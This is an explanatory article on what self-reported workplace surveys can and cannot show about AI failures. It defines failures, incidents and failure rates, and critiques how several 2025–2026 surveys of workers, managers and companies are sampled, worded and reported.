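# What self-reported workplace surveys can and cannot tell us about AI failures

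## What it means to measure AI failures at work

Many employers now use artificial intelligence to draft documents, answer customers and write code, and some of its output is wrong. Much of the public evidence on how often this happens comes from surveys in which workers or managers report what they have seen. In September 2026, for instance, TRADESAFE, a US supplier of workplace safety equipment, polled 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Of these, 20% reported seeing an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-generated safety document, according to *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026), an article for the trade site Human Resources Director.

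The 20% is the share of respondents who said they had witnessed an adverse outcome, or about 100 people if the base is all 514. It counts people rather than documents, so it cannot mean that a fifth of AI-written safety documents cause harm. It also relies on what people reported, which may differ from what happened. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reported that 20% of workers "have witnessed an adverse outcome", while Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) reported that 20% "said they witnessed" one. The second, more cautious wording is the accurate one. "Adverse outcome" was also a broad category that included near misses and failed inspections as well as injuries.

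### One office, 1,000 documents

A hypothetical office of 40 people helps distinguish the terms. Over a year, its AI assistant drafts 1,000 letters, quotes and procedures. Sixty of the drafts contain a substantive mistake, such as a wrong price or a missing step. Colleagues checking the drafts catch and correct 45 of these, and the other 15 go out. Ten of the 15 cause no trouble because nobody relies on the faulty line. Three nearly cause harm. In one case, a client spots a wrong account number an hour before making a payment. The remaining two do cause harm. A letter with the wrong date wastes a customer's afternoon, and a quote with a missing zero costs the firm $20,000.

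A failure is a case in which an AI system in real use gives a wrong output or takes a wrong or unintended action, whether or not anyone notices. The office had 60 failures, including the 45 that staff repaired. Failures are hard to count because some may go unnoticed, so nobody in the office could come up with the total of 60 from memory. Someone would have to grade all 1,000 drafts against a fixed standard, and many kinds of work have no agreed standard.

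An incident is a failure that led to harm or nearly did, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. By these definitions, the office had five incidents, three of them near misses. Deciding what counts as a near miss takes some judgement. A manager who logged every correction at the checking stage as one would report 48 near misses instead of three, even though the assistant had performed no differently.

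Lawmakers and database editors define AI incidents differently, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts both alleged harms and near harms. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. The EU's AI Act requires reporting of a "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The office's year would include five incidents under the database's definition, at most two under the OECD's, and almost certainly none under the AI Act's.

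Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If nine of the 15 faulty documents repeat the same outdated tax rate, an engineer looking for the cause would call that one fault. But someone calculating a failure rate should count nine failures, so that the numerator and denominator are both numbers of documents.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, counted in units such as outputs, tasks or hours of use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The office had 60 failures in 1,000 documents, a rate of 6%. The rate depends on the unit of exposure. If each document contains 20 factual statements and each faulty document has one false statement,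 the same year yields 60 failures in 20,000 statements, or 0.3%. Both rates are correct, so a reader needs to know the unit to tell what a percentage measures.

Severity is how much harm an incident did, in injury, money, time or rights. It varies independently of the failure rate. A second office whose assistant misspelled 200 headings would have a failure rate of 20% but very little harm. Average severity is of limited use because a single large loss can dominate it. The first office's two harmful documents cost about $10,000 on average, but one wasted an afternoon and the other lost $20,000.

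Mengesha and colleagues use these distinctions to explain why a raw count of AI incidents is so hard to interpret. At least three things feed into it: how widely people use the systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. As a rough product:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × chance that an incident gets reported

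If an assistant drafts 1,000 documents in a year, 0.5% of them lead to an incident, and staff report 40% of the incidents, the office's manager hears of two. If the manager hears of four the next year, the count alone can't show whether the assistant drafted twice as many documents, its incident rate doubled, or staff became twice as likely to report incidents.

### From a failure to a published percentage

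An AI failure shows up in a survey result only if someone notices it, blames AI for it and remembers it. A pollster then has to reach that person, get a truthful answer and count it. The survey misses people at every step, and it also counts some people who saw no such failure.

Suppose a pollster asks the office's 40 staff at the end of the year whether they have seen an error in an AI-written document lead to an adverse outcome, including a near miss. Twelve of them encountered one of the five incidents, because they handled the document or took the complaint. Nine of the twelve noticed that something was wrong. Two of the nine blamed the colleague who signed the letter, which leaves seven. Attribution is researchers' term for deciding that AI, and not a person or another system, caused an outcome. By December one of the seven has forgotten the episode, so six people could still report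 an incident.

The pollster reaches only 20 of the 40 staff, including four of the six. One of the four approved the bad quote herself and answers no. The other three truthfully answer yes. Another respondent also answers yes, thinking of a botched letter that a colleague in fact typed by hand. This is a false positive, a report of an event that does not fit the definition. The poll therefore records four yes answers from 20 respondents, or 20%.

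The pollster still has to decide whether to count the five respondents, out of 20, who answered no but have no idea how the office's documents get written. If the pollster leaves them out as unable to judge, the headline figure rises from four in 20, or 20%, to four in 15, or 27%.

Most of these steps lower the percentage, but false positives raise it, and so does telescoping, in which people remember an old event as recent and report it for the wrong period. The percentage therefore can't safely be treated as a minimum. It also depends on how widely news spreads within a workplace. If the manager had explained the $20,000 loss at a staff-wide meeting, nearly everyone could have answered yes because of one document.

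The office's year supports several percentages, all of them arithmetically sound:

| Figure | Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 60 wrong drafts | 1,000 drafts | 6% |
| Wrong documents that went out | 15 documents | 1,000 drafts | 1.5% |
| Incident rate | 5 incidents | 1,000 drafts | 0.5% |
| Documents that did harm | 2 documents | 1,000 drafts | 0.2% |
| Share of respondents | 4 people | 20 people surveyed | 20% |

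Mengesha and colleagues propose that, before counting anything, an analyst should write down who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. The subject can be people, documents, conversations or whole deployments, so one harm can raise several legitimate questions with different answers. For the office, one such question is how many of the documents that the assistant drafted and staff sent out led to harm in a year. The TRADESAFE figure fits this template less easily. The subjects are workers in certain trades and the event is a reported sighting, but Tilo's account gives no period, and we can't tell from the 20% how many AI-written documents each worker had come across.

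### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask about many workplaces at once. In a worker survey, employees or managers report what they themselves did or saw, while in a company survey, one employee answers for a whole organisation. Researchers then calculate the share of responding people or companies that gave a particular answer.

Incident databases collect individual cases. Editors or software gather them mostly from news reports, and companies sometimes file them because the law requires it. The databases count only incidents that became known, after a series of filters much like the survey chain. A local paper might report the office's $20,000 quote, but it would not report the wasted afternoon. The count usually can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times AI was used in total.

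Usage logs, also called telemetry, are software records of what an AI system did and how people used it. They include the total number of outputs or sessions, which the other records lack, so analysts can calculate the rate of flagged outputs, corrections or complaints. A log would show that the assistant drafted the quote and that somebody sent it, but perhaps not that the price was wrong. An employer's logs also miss whatever staff do on personal accounts.

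Controlled field studies are studies of real work in which researchers decide who uses AI, or grade outputs against a fixed standard. The researchers divide the number of errors by the number of tasks or outputs examined, which comes closest to a failure rate. But these studies are small, so they can miss rare failures. If a team graded a random 100 of the office's 1,000 drafts, it would expect to find about six wrong ones, but it would miss both of the harmful documents about four times in five.

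### Who needs which number

An employer deciding whether to have a person check every draft needs the failure rate to estimate how many errors the checking will find, and the severity of those errors to estimate how much catching them will save. At ten minutes a draft, the office spends about 167 hours a year to catch 45 errors, or nearly four hours for each. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the 45 errors would have cost. A survey finding that 20% of staff have seen something go wrong gives neither the failure rate nor the severity, though it may be a good reason to collect both.

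When the count of AI failures rises, regulators have to work out why. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that controls on deployment or access may work best if the count is rising because AI is used more widely, but that regulators should focus on the causes of harm if each use is becoming more harmful. The AI Act already ties reporting deadlines to severity. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

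Such figures are mainly useful to researchers for checking the tests that developers run before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that those tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that the same system can respond differently to the same input. It therefore argues for measuring systems after release, with methods ranging from field studies to incident monitoring. A test score is usually a rate per task, so to check it against results in an office, a researcher needs a rate per task from that office, with the same definition of a wrong answer.

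## What worker and company surveys have asked and found

Surveys of AI at work ask about events ranging from vaguely worded instructions to serious injuries. The sponsor chooses the event, the period and the group of people who get the question, and readers need to know all three to interpret a percentage. The TRADESAFE poll is a good example because it covers nearly the whole range of events in one questionnaire.

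### Faulty safety documents

TRADESAFE published its poll on 6 October 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety. The company sells lockout/tagout devices, which keep a machine switched off while someone works on it. The poll covered documents that tell workers how to do such jobs safely, including written procedures, hazard assessments and notes for toolbox talks (short safety briefings that crews hold on site).

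The percentages Tilo reports describe different groups of people. Of the 514 respondents, 399 could see how their workplace creates safety documents. Of those 399, 51% (about 203 people) said their organisation uses generative AI to help draft them. Tilo also reports that 49% of respondents said someone independently reviews the AI drafts before use, but doesn't state the base for that figure. It is probably 49% of the 203, or about 100 people, because only people whose organisation uses AI could sensibly answer the question.

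The visibility figures are also hard to reconcile. The 399 make up 78% of the sample, yet only 76% of company leaders and 31% of frontline workers said they had visibility. The figures are consistent if nearly all the supervisors and safety professionals had it and frontline workers made up less than a third of the sample. In that case, the "workers" in the headlines were mostly leaders, managers and safety staff. Alternatively, TRADESAFE may have applied a stricter test of visibility when it compared roles.

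Of the respondents, 36% said they had personally come across a faulty AI-written safety document. According to Tilo, the faults might include an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing hazard step. EHS Today also mentions incorrect information. These faults differ a lot in seriousness. Someone could lose a hand if a lockout procedure omits cutting the power, while a vague sentence may only lead a worker to ask a supervisor. Neither Tilo nor EHS Today breaks down the 36% by type of fault.

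Twenty percent of respondents reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error: 11% reported near misses, 7% minor injuries, 6% failed inspections, 5% damage to equipment or property, and 3% serious injuries. These add up to 32%, so some respondents must have reported more than one kind. Because of this overlap, the published figures show only that between 7% and 15% of respondents reported actual injury or damage. The share is 7% if everyone who reported damage or a serious injury also reported a minor injury, and 15% if nobody reported more than one of the three.

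The smallest figure, for serious injury, represents very few people. About 15 respondents reported one if the base is all 514, about 12 if it is the 399 with visibility, and about six if it is only those whose organisation uses AI for these documents.

Answers about review varied widely by role. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today correctly wrote that the other 77% of safety professionals "do not report" independent review. Only 18% of workers said their workplace has a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. EHS Today reported this result less carefully, writing that 82% "say there is not" one, although some of them may not have known.

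TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment within the poll. According to Tilo, it showed respondents a faulty safety procedure and told them, at random, that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had checked it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had checked it. In the unchecked version, where the procedure caused a serious injury, 28% blamed company leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who had dealt with the document. The combined share blaming leadership or the safety department was 56% in that version, 49% when a person had written the procedure, and 39% when someone had checked the AI's draft.

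If each version went to a third of the sample, or about 171 people, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is roughly ten percentage points. The seven-point gap between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure could therefore be chance. The 17-point gap between the reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is too large to be chance, and because respondents received versions at random, the mention of review probably caused it. This is the best-designed part of the poll, but it measures whom people blame for a hypothetical injury, not how often AI drafts contain mistakes.

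### Errors that managers saw in their staff's work

In January 2026, Resume.org, which sells an AI-powered résumé builder, surveyed 1,146 US managers about mistakes their direct reports had made with AI tools. Its press release, *AI Slop Crisis* (Resume.org, 2026), reports that 70% had witnessed at least one AI-related mistake in the past year. Of all the managers surveyed, 43% had seen such mistakes several times and 12% many times. The remaining 15% had seen them less often.

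Here the respondent is a manager reporting on other people's work, and the mistakes are ones people made while using AI, not ones the AI made alone. An employee who pastes in an invented statistic counts. An employee who gives the tool last year's price list and gets last year's prices back presumably counts too, even though the AI did what it was told. Each manager also answers for a whole team, so a manager with 20 direct reports has had many more chances to see a mistake than a manager with one.

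Human Resources Director's *Workers' AI errors proving costly to employers* reports the more detailed percentages only for managers who had seen a mistake. Of these managers, 58% reported factual inaccuracies, which is about 41% of all managers surveyed. More than half of the same group had seen AI miss important context, 41% had seen low-quality content and 35% had seen poor recommendations. Low quality and poor advice are matters of judgement, unlike factual errors, which can be checked against a source.

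It is less clear whether the figures on consequences are shares of all managers or only of those who had seen an AI mistake. Human Resources Director writes that 58% "of managers" had been personally affected, that nearly 40% said clients had been, and that 59% had spent extra time correcting or redoing work. If these are shares of only the managers who had seen a mistake, about 28% of all managers reported an effect on clients. Nearly one in five said AI mistakes had cost their business more than $10,000, and 5% put the loss above $50,000. That 5% is about 57 people if it is a share of all managers, or about 40 if it is a share of those who had seen a mistake.

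The first paragraph of the press release combines these results in a way that makes Resume.org's finding sound much more serious than it was. It describes the 70% as having seen "AI-related errors that carry significant business consequences", including losses above $50,000. But the 70% had seen at least one mistake of any size, and at most one in 20 reported a loss that large.

### What employees said about their own use

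GoTo, which sells communications and remote IT support software, surveyed 1,250 full-time knowledge workers with the research agency Workplace Intelligence between November 2025 and January 2026. The workers lived in ten countries, including the US, Germany, India and Brazil. In GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), 43% of employees said they had used AI-generated content despite suspecting that it was low quality or might contain errors or fabricated information. The share was 57% among Generation Z workers, 44% among millennials and about a third among older workers.

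The 43% is the share of employees who said they had passed on AI output they suspected was faulty. They may never have found out whether it was, so many of those outputs could have been sound. The figure also leaves out employees who passed on a wrong answer without suspecting anything, which is arguably more worrying. The answer options mixed experience with intention, since another 20% said they might do it and 37% said they would not. GoTo found that 82% of employees use AI at work. If the 43% is a share of all employees, including the 18% who don't, then about 52% of AI users had knowingly passed on suspect output.

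GoTo came closer to counting failures when it asked employees about their colleagues' work. In its survey, 59% of employees said they now review AI-generated content from co-workers or direct reports, and 79% of these reviewers said they regularly receive outputs that are low quality or contain errors. That means about 47% of all employees reported regularly receiving such material. GoTo did not specify how often "regularly" meant, so it could be one document a day or one a month.

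GoTo also reports that 77% say AI-generated work takes longer to review than human work, but it is again unclear which group this percentage describes. In the full study, the figure comes right after the sentence about reviewers, which suggests that it covers only them. The press release, *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI* (GoTo, 2026), attributes it to "most respondents". If only reviewers answered, the 77% is about 45% of employees, which is less than half.

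Fourteen percent of the employees said they had reported an AI error to a manager or leader and been told to stay quiet. Seventeen percent admitted blaming AI for a mistake they had made, rising to 30% in Generation Z. Surveys that ask people whether AI caused a problem will therefore count some human mistakes as AI errors.

The University of Melbourne ran the largest worker survey on the subject, which it funded together with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Panel members filled in the questionnaire online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, according to the study's web page, so the answers are almost two years old. AI systems have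 improved greatly since then, and people use them for different work.

According to the researchers' summary, over half of employees said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI. With that wording, one mistake at some point would be enough for a yes. The press release, which the Rwandan newspaper The New Times carried, gives the exact figure of 56%, but with the present-tense wording that people "are making mistakes". The 56% is probably a share of a narrower group than all employees, because about 58% of employees regularly use AI at work. If it covered everyone, nearly every regular user would have had to make such a mistake.

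As with Resume.org's question, the wording attributes the mistake to the person. Two thirds of employees in the Melbourne study said they rely on AI output without evaluating it. A mistake made this way has two causes, a wrong output and a missing check. Someone who misread a correct AI summary could also answer yes, even though the AI hadn't failed.

The results vary widely by country. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) country snapshots, 46% in New Zealand, 59% in Australia and 73% in China said they had made mistakes due to AI. The shares admitting inappropriate use were 34%, 46% and 75%, respectively. These differences don't show that AI systems fail more often in China than in New Zealand. Heavier users have more opportunities to make a mistake, and Gillespie and colleagues found that 72% of employees in emerging economies use AI regularly, compared with 49% in advanced ones.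 People in different countries may also differ in how readily they admit to a mistake.

"Workslop", a still looser category that became popular in 2025, is AI-written work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Fortune (2025) describes a survey of full-time employees in which 40% said a colleague had sent them something in the past month that they would call workslop. Its examples include a memo full of stuffy words and a report that feels hollow on a close reading, either of which could be entirely accurate. Respondents decide what counts, so two colleagues might well disagree about the same memo.

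In January 2026, the careers site Zety surveyed 1,000 US employees about workslop, including only people who had already encountered it. The results can show how these people feel about AI-written work or what they think would help, but not how common workslop is, because everyone in the sample had seen some. A headline that gave a share of "employees" from this survey would be wrong unless it specified employees who had encountered workslop.

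### What workers did with AI outputs

The research organisation Epoch AI instead asked people how much they changed what AI gave them. With the polling company Ipsos, it surveyed 1,106 employed US adults from 10 to 19 July 2026. Ipsos (2026) used a probability sample of 1,747 adults, meaning that every member of the population had a known chance of selection. The questionnaire and data are public, so readers can check the question wording behind each percentage.

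Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers ten common tasks, including analysing data, reading work documents, maintaining records and designing software. For each task, workers said whether they use AI, how much of the task it performs, whether it saves time and how much they edit the results. Across the tasks where they used AI, workers kept 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including only 6% with no changes. They revised 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

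For these figures, workers gave one answer for each kind of task, describing how they usually treat the results. An employee who uses AI for 200 data analyses a month and another who uses it for two would each contribute one answer. Nobody counted individual documents, so the figures are not a failure rate, even though the percentages refer to outputs rather than people.

Editing is also a poor guide to error. People rewrite correct drafts whose style they dislike and keep wrong ones when they haven't noticed the mistake. Epoch AI cautions that "editing burden is not a direct measure of output quality". In GoTo's survey, 43% of employees had used output that they suspected was faulty. In Epoch AI's survey, such output would appear among the 66% kept with few or no changes.

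The two surveys also report different results on how usable AI output is, but the results are compatible because the questionnaires classify small corrections differently. In GoTo's survey, 76% of employees said that AI tools often provide outputs that need revision. Epoch AI's respondents kept two thirds of outputs with minor edits at most, but used only 6% unchanged. A change as small as a new greeting would count as a revision in GoTo's survey and a minor edit in Epoch AI's.

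Time spent is another indirect sign of trouble. Epoch AI's respondents reported that roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before. Some of that extra time may go to fixing errors, but people may also be doing more of the task or doing it better, and a question about time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One person answering for a company

GoTo put a second set of questions to 1,250 IT decision-makers, who answered for their companies, in the same ten countries over the same months. A quarter said AI mistakes had negatively affected customers or clients, 23% said they had affected the company financially, and 16% said they had seriously disrupted business operations. GoTo gives no reference period, so a yes could refer to a mistake made last week or to one made by a chatbot that the company stopped using in 2023.

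All three items ask about consequences, so an AI mistake that staff caught in time should not count. That makes them stricter than the questions about workslop or poor drafts. The threshold is still low, because a customer counts as negatively affected whether they received an apology for a wrong delivery date or lost their savings. Only the item on operations specifies severity, with the word "seriously", and one passage of GoTo's study omits that word.

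GoTo blurs these results further in its press release, which states that nearly one in four IT leaders report that AI mistakes have affected "customers, clients, or their company's bottom line". Read literally, this is the share who reported an effect on customers, a financial effect, or both. Since 25% reported the first and 23% the second, that share must be between 25% and 48%. The figure therefore describes two similar percentages rather than the combined share, which could be almost twice as high.

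Companies' answers also cover very different amounts of AI use. A firm with 50 employees and one with 50,000 each give a single yes or no, though the larger one may produce a thousand times as many AI outputs. Even if 25% of companies report a harmed customer, the share of customers harmed could be tiny.

Other company surveys have found much larger percentages by asking about broader events, especially those involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, 80% of the 353 respondents reported "unintended actions" by agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 47% had had an incident involving an agent. In October 2026, the British standards organisation BSI found that 75% reported an "AI failure".

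SailPoint asked about unintended actions by agents and the Cloud Security Alliance asked about incidents, so the difference between SailPoint's 80% and the Alliance's 47% does not mean that the Alliance surveyed companies with safer agents. An agent that opens the wrong folder and closes it again has taken an unintended action, but few security teams would log an incident. The same company could truthfully answer yes to SailPoint and no to the Cloud Security Alliance. "AI failure" is broader still, because it need not involve an agent, and a respondent might apply it to a wrong answer, a system outage or a project that never made money.

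### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table lists the surveys whose events and periods can be compared. The three TRADESAFE rows differ only in the event, but each of the other rows has a different group of respondents and a different event.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Reference period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADESAFE | US workers in industry and trades | Saw a faulty AI-generated safety document | None reported | 36% |
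| TRADESAFE | Same | Saw an adverse outcome linked to such a fault | None reported | 20% |
| TRADESAFE | Same | Saw a serious injury linked to such a fault | None reported | 3% |
| Resume.org | US managers | Saw a direct report make an AI-related mistake | Past 12 months | 70% |
| GoTo, employees | Knowledge workers in ten countries | Used AI output despite suspecting a fault | None reported | 43% |
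| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries | Made a mistake at work due to AI | None in the summary | 56% |
| Workslop survey in Fortune | Full-time employees | Received "workslop" from a colleague | Past month | 40% |
| Epoch AI | Employed US adults | Kept AI output with minor edits at most | Current use | 66% of outputs |
| GoTo, IT leaders | IT decision-makers in ten countries | AI mistakes negatively affected customers or clients | None reported | 25% |

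A higher percentage in these surveys does not necessarily mean a worse failure. The highest figure, the managers' 70%, includes factual errors that took five minutes to fix, while the lowest, the 3% for serious injuries, includes people who may have seen a co-worker badly hurt. In the TRADESAFE poll, the figure falls from 36% to 3% as the event becomes more serious, with the same respondents and the same AI systems. A sponsor could accurately use any of the poll's three results as a headline.

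Averaging the figures would be no better. The mean of 70%, 56% and 40% is about 55%, but it doesn't measure any one thing, because the first figure concerns other people's mistakes, the second concerns respondents' own, and the third concerns documents that may have had no mistakes. Epoch AI's figure can't be included in the average because a high percentage there means that people were keeping most of what AI produced.

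The reference period can change a result as much as the definition does. In the workslop survey, 40% of employees had received workslop in the past month. Over a full year, the figure would still be 40% if the same people received it every month, but more than 99% if it reached a new random 40% each month. The true annual figure lies somewhere between, so it could be higher or lower than Resume.org's 70% over 12 months. Surveys that don't specify a period are even harder to compare, because people who have used AI for three years have had more time to see something go wrong than recent users.

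Surveys also differ in how much AI use each respondent answers for. Employees report on their own conduct, managers on a team and IT leaders on a company. If an employee sent a client a wrong invoice because of an AI error, the employee might report a mistake due to AI, the manager might report a direct report's error, and the IT leader might report harm to a customer. A reader who added up the three surveys would count one event as three.

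Broad wording is sometimes appropriate. An employer who wants to know whether staff waste time on poor AI drafts has good reason to ask about workslop, even though much of it contains no false statement, while someone concerned with injuries needs to ask about injuries. But a percentage is misleading when a writer leaves out the survey question and cites the figure as the share of workplaces where "AI fails".

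### What the answers do establish

Surveys are more reliable for showing that a type of failure occurs at all. In TRADESAFE's survey, 36% of respondents said they had personally seen a faulty AI-drafted safety procedure, which suggests that these procedures don't always get a careful check before they reach the shop floor. A great many of those answers would have to be mistaken or invented to erase the finding entirely. The same applies to managers' reports of factual inaccuracies in their staff's work and to reviewers' reports of regularly receiving poor AI output from colleagues.

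About six to 15 people told TRADESAFE that they had seen a serious injury linked to a faulty AI document. With so few reports, most could have come from people who ticked the wrong box or blamed AI for an accident with another cause. The answers give a safety regulator good reason to look for and investigate such injuries, but they don't confirm that any occurred. Confirming one would require the document, the accident record and an account of how the document led to the accident.

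Surveys also directly measure how views differ between roles, because they ask people for those views. TRADESAFE found a gap of 51 percentage points between leaders and safety professionals. The published accounts don't give the size of each group, but even with only 30 people in each, chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 22 points 19 times out of 20. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though this doesn't show what caused it.

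GoTo also found large gaps between employees and IT leaders. While 84% of employees said their company wasn't doing enough to encourage responsible AI use, only 48% of IT leaders agreed. Similarly, 80% of employees thought most workers weren't getting proper training, compared with 60% of IT leaders. And 69% of employees said they weren't very familiar with AI's practical applications for their role, but only 29% of IT leaders recognised this problem.

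However, similar shares of the two groups in GoTo's survey, 49% of employees and 52% of IT leaders, said their company doesn't always require a person to review or approve AI outputs. They therefore mostly agreed about the rule but disagreed about whether the company was doing enough. In TRADESAFE's poll, leaders and safety professionals disagreed about whether review takes place at all. Both could be describing their own workplaces accurately, because they need not have worked for the same firms. An employer could settle the question by asking both groups in one company and then checking which documents carry a reviewer's signature.

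## Who is sampled and who pays

A survey percentage describes the people who answered. Whether it also describes other workers or companies depends on how the pollster found those people, and can also depend on who paid for the questions.

### Random samples and paid volunteers

A pollster draws a probability sample by picking at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the US polling organisation sends letters to randomly chosen American home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who signed up to answer online surveys, usually for pay and sometimes after seeing a social media advertisement. Opt-in surveys cost less because persuading randomly chosen strangers to take part takes time.

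News reports often quote a margin of error for both random-sample surveys and surveys of volunteers, but it only has a clear meaning for random samples. Suppose 20% of all workers in some trade have seen an AI error cause trouble. If a pollster picks 514 workers from that trade at random, the result will land within 3.5 percentage points of 20% about 19 times out of 20, and those 3.5 points are the margin of error. When people volunteer for a survey, the margin of error doesn't measure how far they differ from everyone else.

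A bigger sample doesn't correct selection bias. Say 10% of workers have seen a certain kind of AI error, and these workers are twice as likely as others to join a survey panel, perhaps because they spend more of the day at a computer. A survey of the panel will estimate that about 18% of workers have seen the error. Increasing the number of respondents from 500 to 50,000 reduces the calculated margin of error from 3.4 points to 0.3, but the estimate stays at about 18% instead of 10%.

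Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Weighting works if panel members resemble other people of the same age and sex, but not if they use AI more than those people do.

According to Pew Research Center, opt-in surveys can match probability polls on the opinions of adults in general, such as presidential approval, but they do worse on young adults and rare behaviours. Random selection does not guarantee accuracy either, since some probability polls in recent elections were far off because the pollsters weighted them badly.

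Among the worker surveys in the previous section, Epoch AI's used a probability sample and the University of Melbourne's used online panels. Tilo's account of the TRADESAFE poll leaves out how the company found its 514 workers. The methodology note for another TRADESAFE survey, *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, describes the 503 respondents in detail but not how they were recruited. The respondents, called "blue-collar workers", were not a cross-section of US workers. Of the 503, 19% were in management and 71% worked in unionised workplaces. Union members made up 21%, compared with about one in ten American workers.

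A margin of error does make sense for TRADESAFE's randomised experiment on blame, but only for differences between the versions among the people surveyed. Other workers might react differently.

### Screening questions and one person's view

Many surveys narrow the sample further with screening questions, which admit only people who give a certain answer. For SailPoint (2025), the research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at large companies about AI agents. Eighty-two percent of their organisations already used agents. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 7% of US firms used AI of any kind to produce goods or services in the first quarter of 2025. The two questions differ a great deal, but so do the companies. A bakery with six employees, for example, has nobody with enterprise security duties, so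 it could not have appeared in SailPoint's sample.

Surveying only companies that use AI agents raises the reported failure rate. If 200 of 1,000 companies use agents, and 100 of those have seen an agent do something unintended, a survey that screens for agent use will report 50%, while a survey of all the companies will report 10%. Both figures are correct, but only the 10% fits a headline about "companies".

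SailPoint's press release says that 80% of companies report unintended actions by their agents, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all respondents or only of the 82% that use agents. If it is a share of all respondents, nearly every company with agents had seen such an action. Otherwise, the figure for the whole sample is about 66%.

Screening also gives paid volunteers a reason to lie, because people who admit they have no security duties may earn nothing. Pew lists military service among the traits that opt-in polls have measured wrongly. A pollster would find it about as hard to check whether somebody manages a company's AI agents as to check whether they served in the military.

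Even an honest and well-qualified respondent may not know what happened elsewhere in the company. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that late in 2025 about 10% to 11% of respondents to the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. That was a simple question, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. It is much harder for an IT manager at a company with 10,000 staff to say whether AI mistakes have harmed customers.

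Many companies also lack records that would help leaders answer survey questions about AI failures. In BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), a press release about a poll of more than 850 business leaders, 32% said their organisation had a process for logging problems with AI tools, and 24% said it monitored employees' use of them. Leaders without a log have to answer from memory and office talk, so they probably miss many small failures. If a questionnaire has no "don't know" option, some leaders who don't know will answer yes or no.

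### Why AI adoption is both 88% and 25%

Estimates of AI adoption show how large these effects can be. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025, and 88% reported that their organisation used AI, according to its *AI at work but not at scale*. A year later the figure was still "nearly nine in ten", according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). But in the Census Bureau's survey, only 24.6% of US businesses used AI in the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

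Part of the gap comes from wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, accounts and administration. The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, and the St. Louis Fed attributes the jump to the new question.

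Wording may explain more than those seven points. Firms in the main European survey are shown a list of eight AI technologies and asked whether they use any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's economists used the European relationship between AI use in production and AI use for any purpose to estimate that 34% of US firms would have said yes to such a question in early 2025. Half that share said yes to the revised Census question, possibly because a list reminds people of tools they wouldn't otherwise think of as AI.

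Survey results also depend on how much weight large firms get. The Census Bureau counts each business once, so a florist affects the result as much as a car maker does. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when the same answers were weighted by number of employees. McKinsey's sample leans towards big companies, and 36% of its 1,719 respondents in 2026 worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

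Firm size alone doesn't explain the gap, though. The programmer Simon Willison charted the Census data by firm size and, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), put adoption at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees. Even if every McKinsey respondent had worked at a firm that large, the adoption rate expected from the Census data would be less than half of McKinsey's figure.

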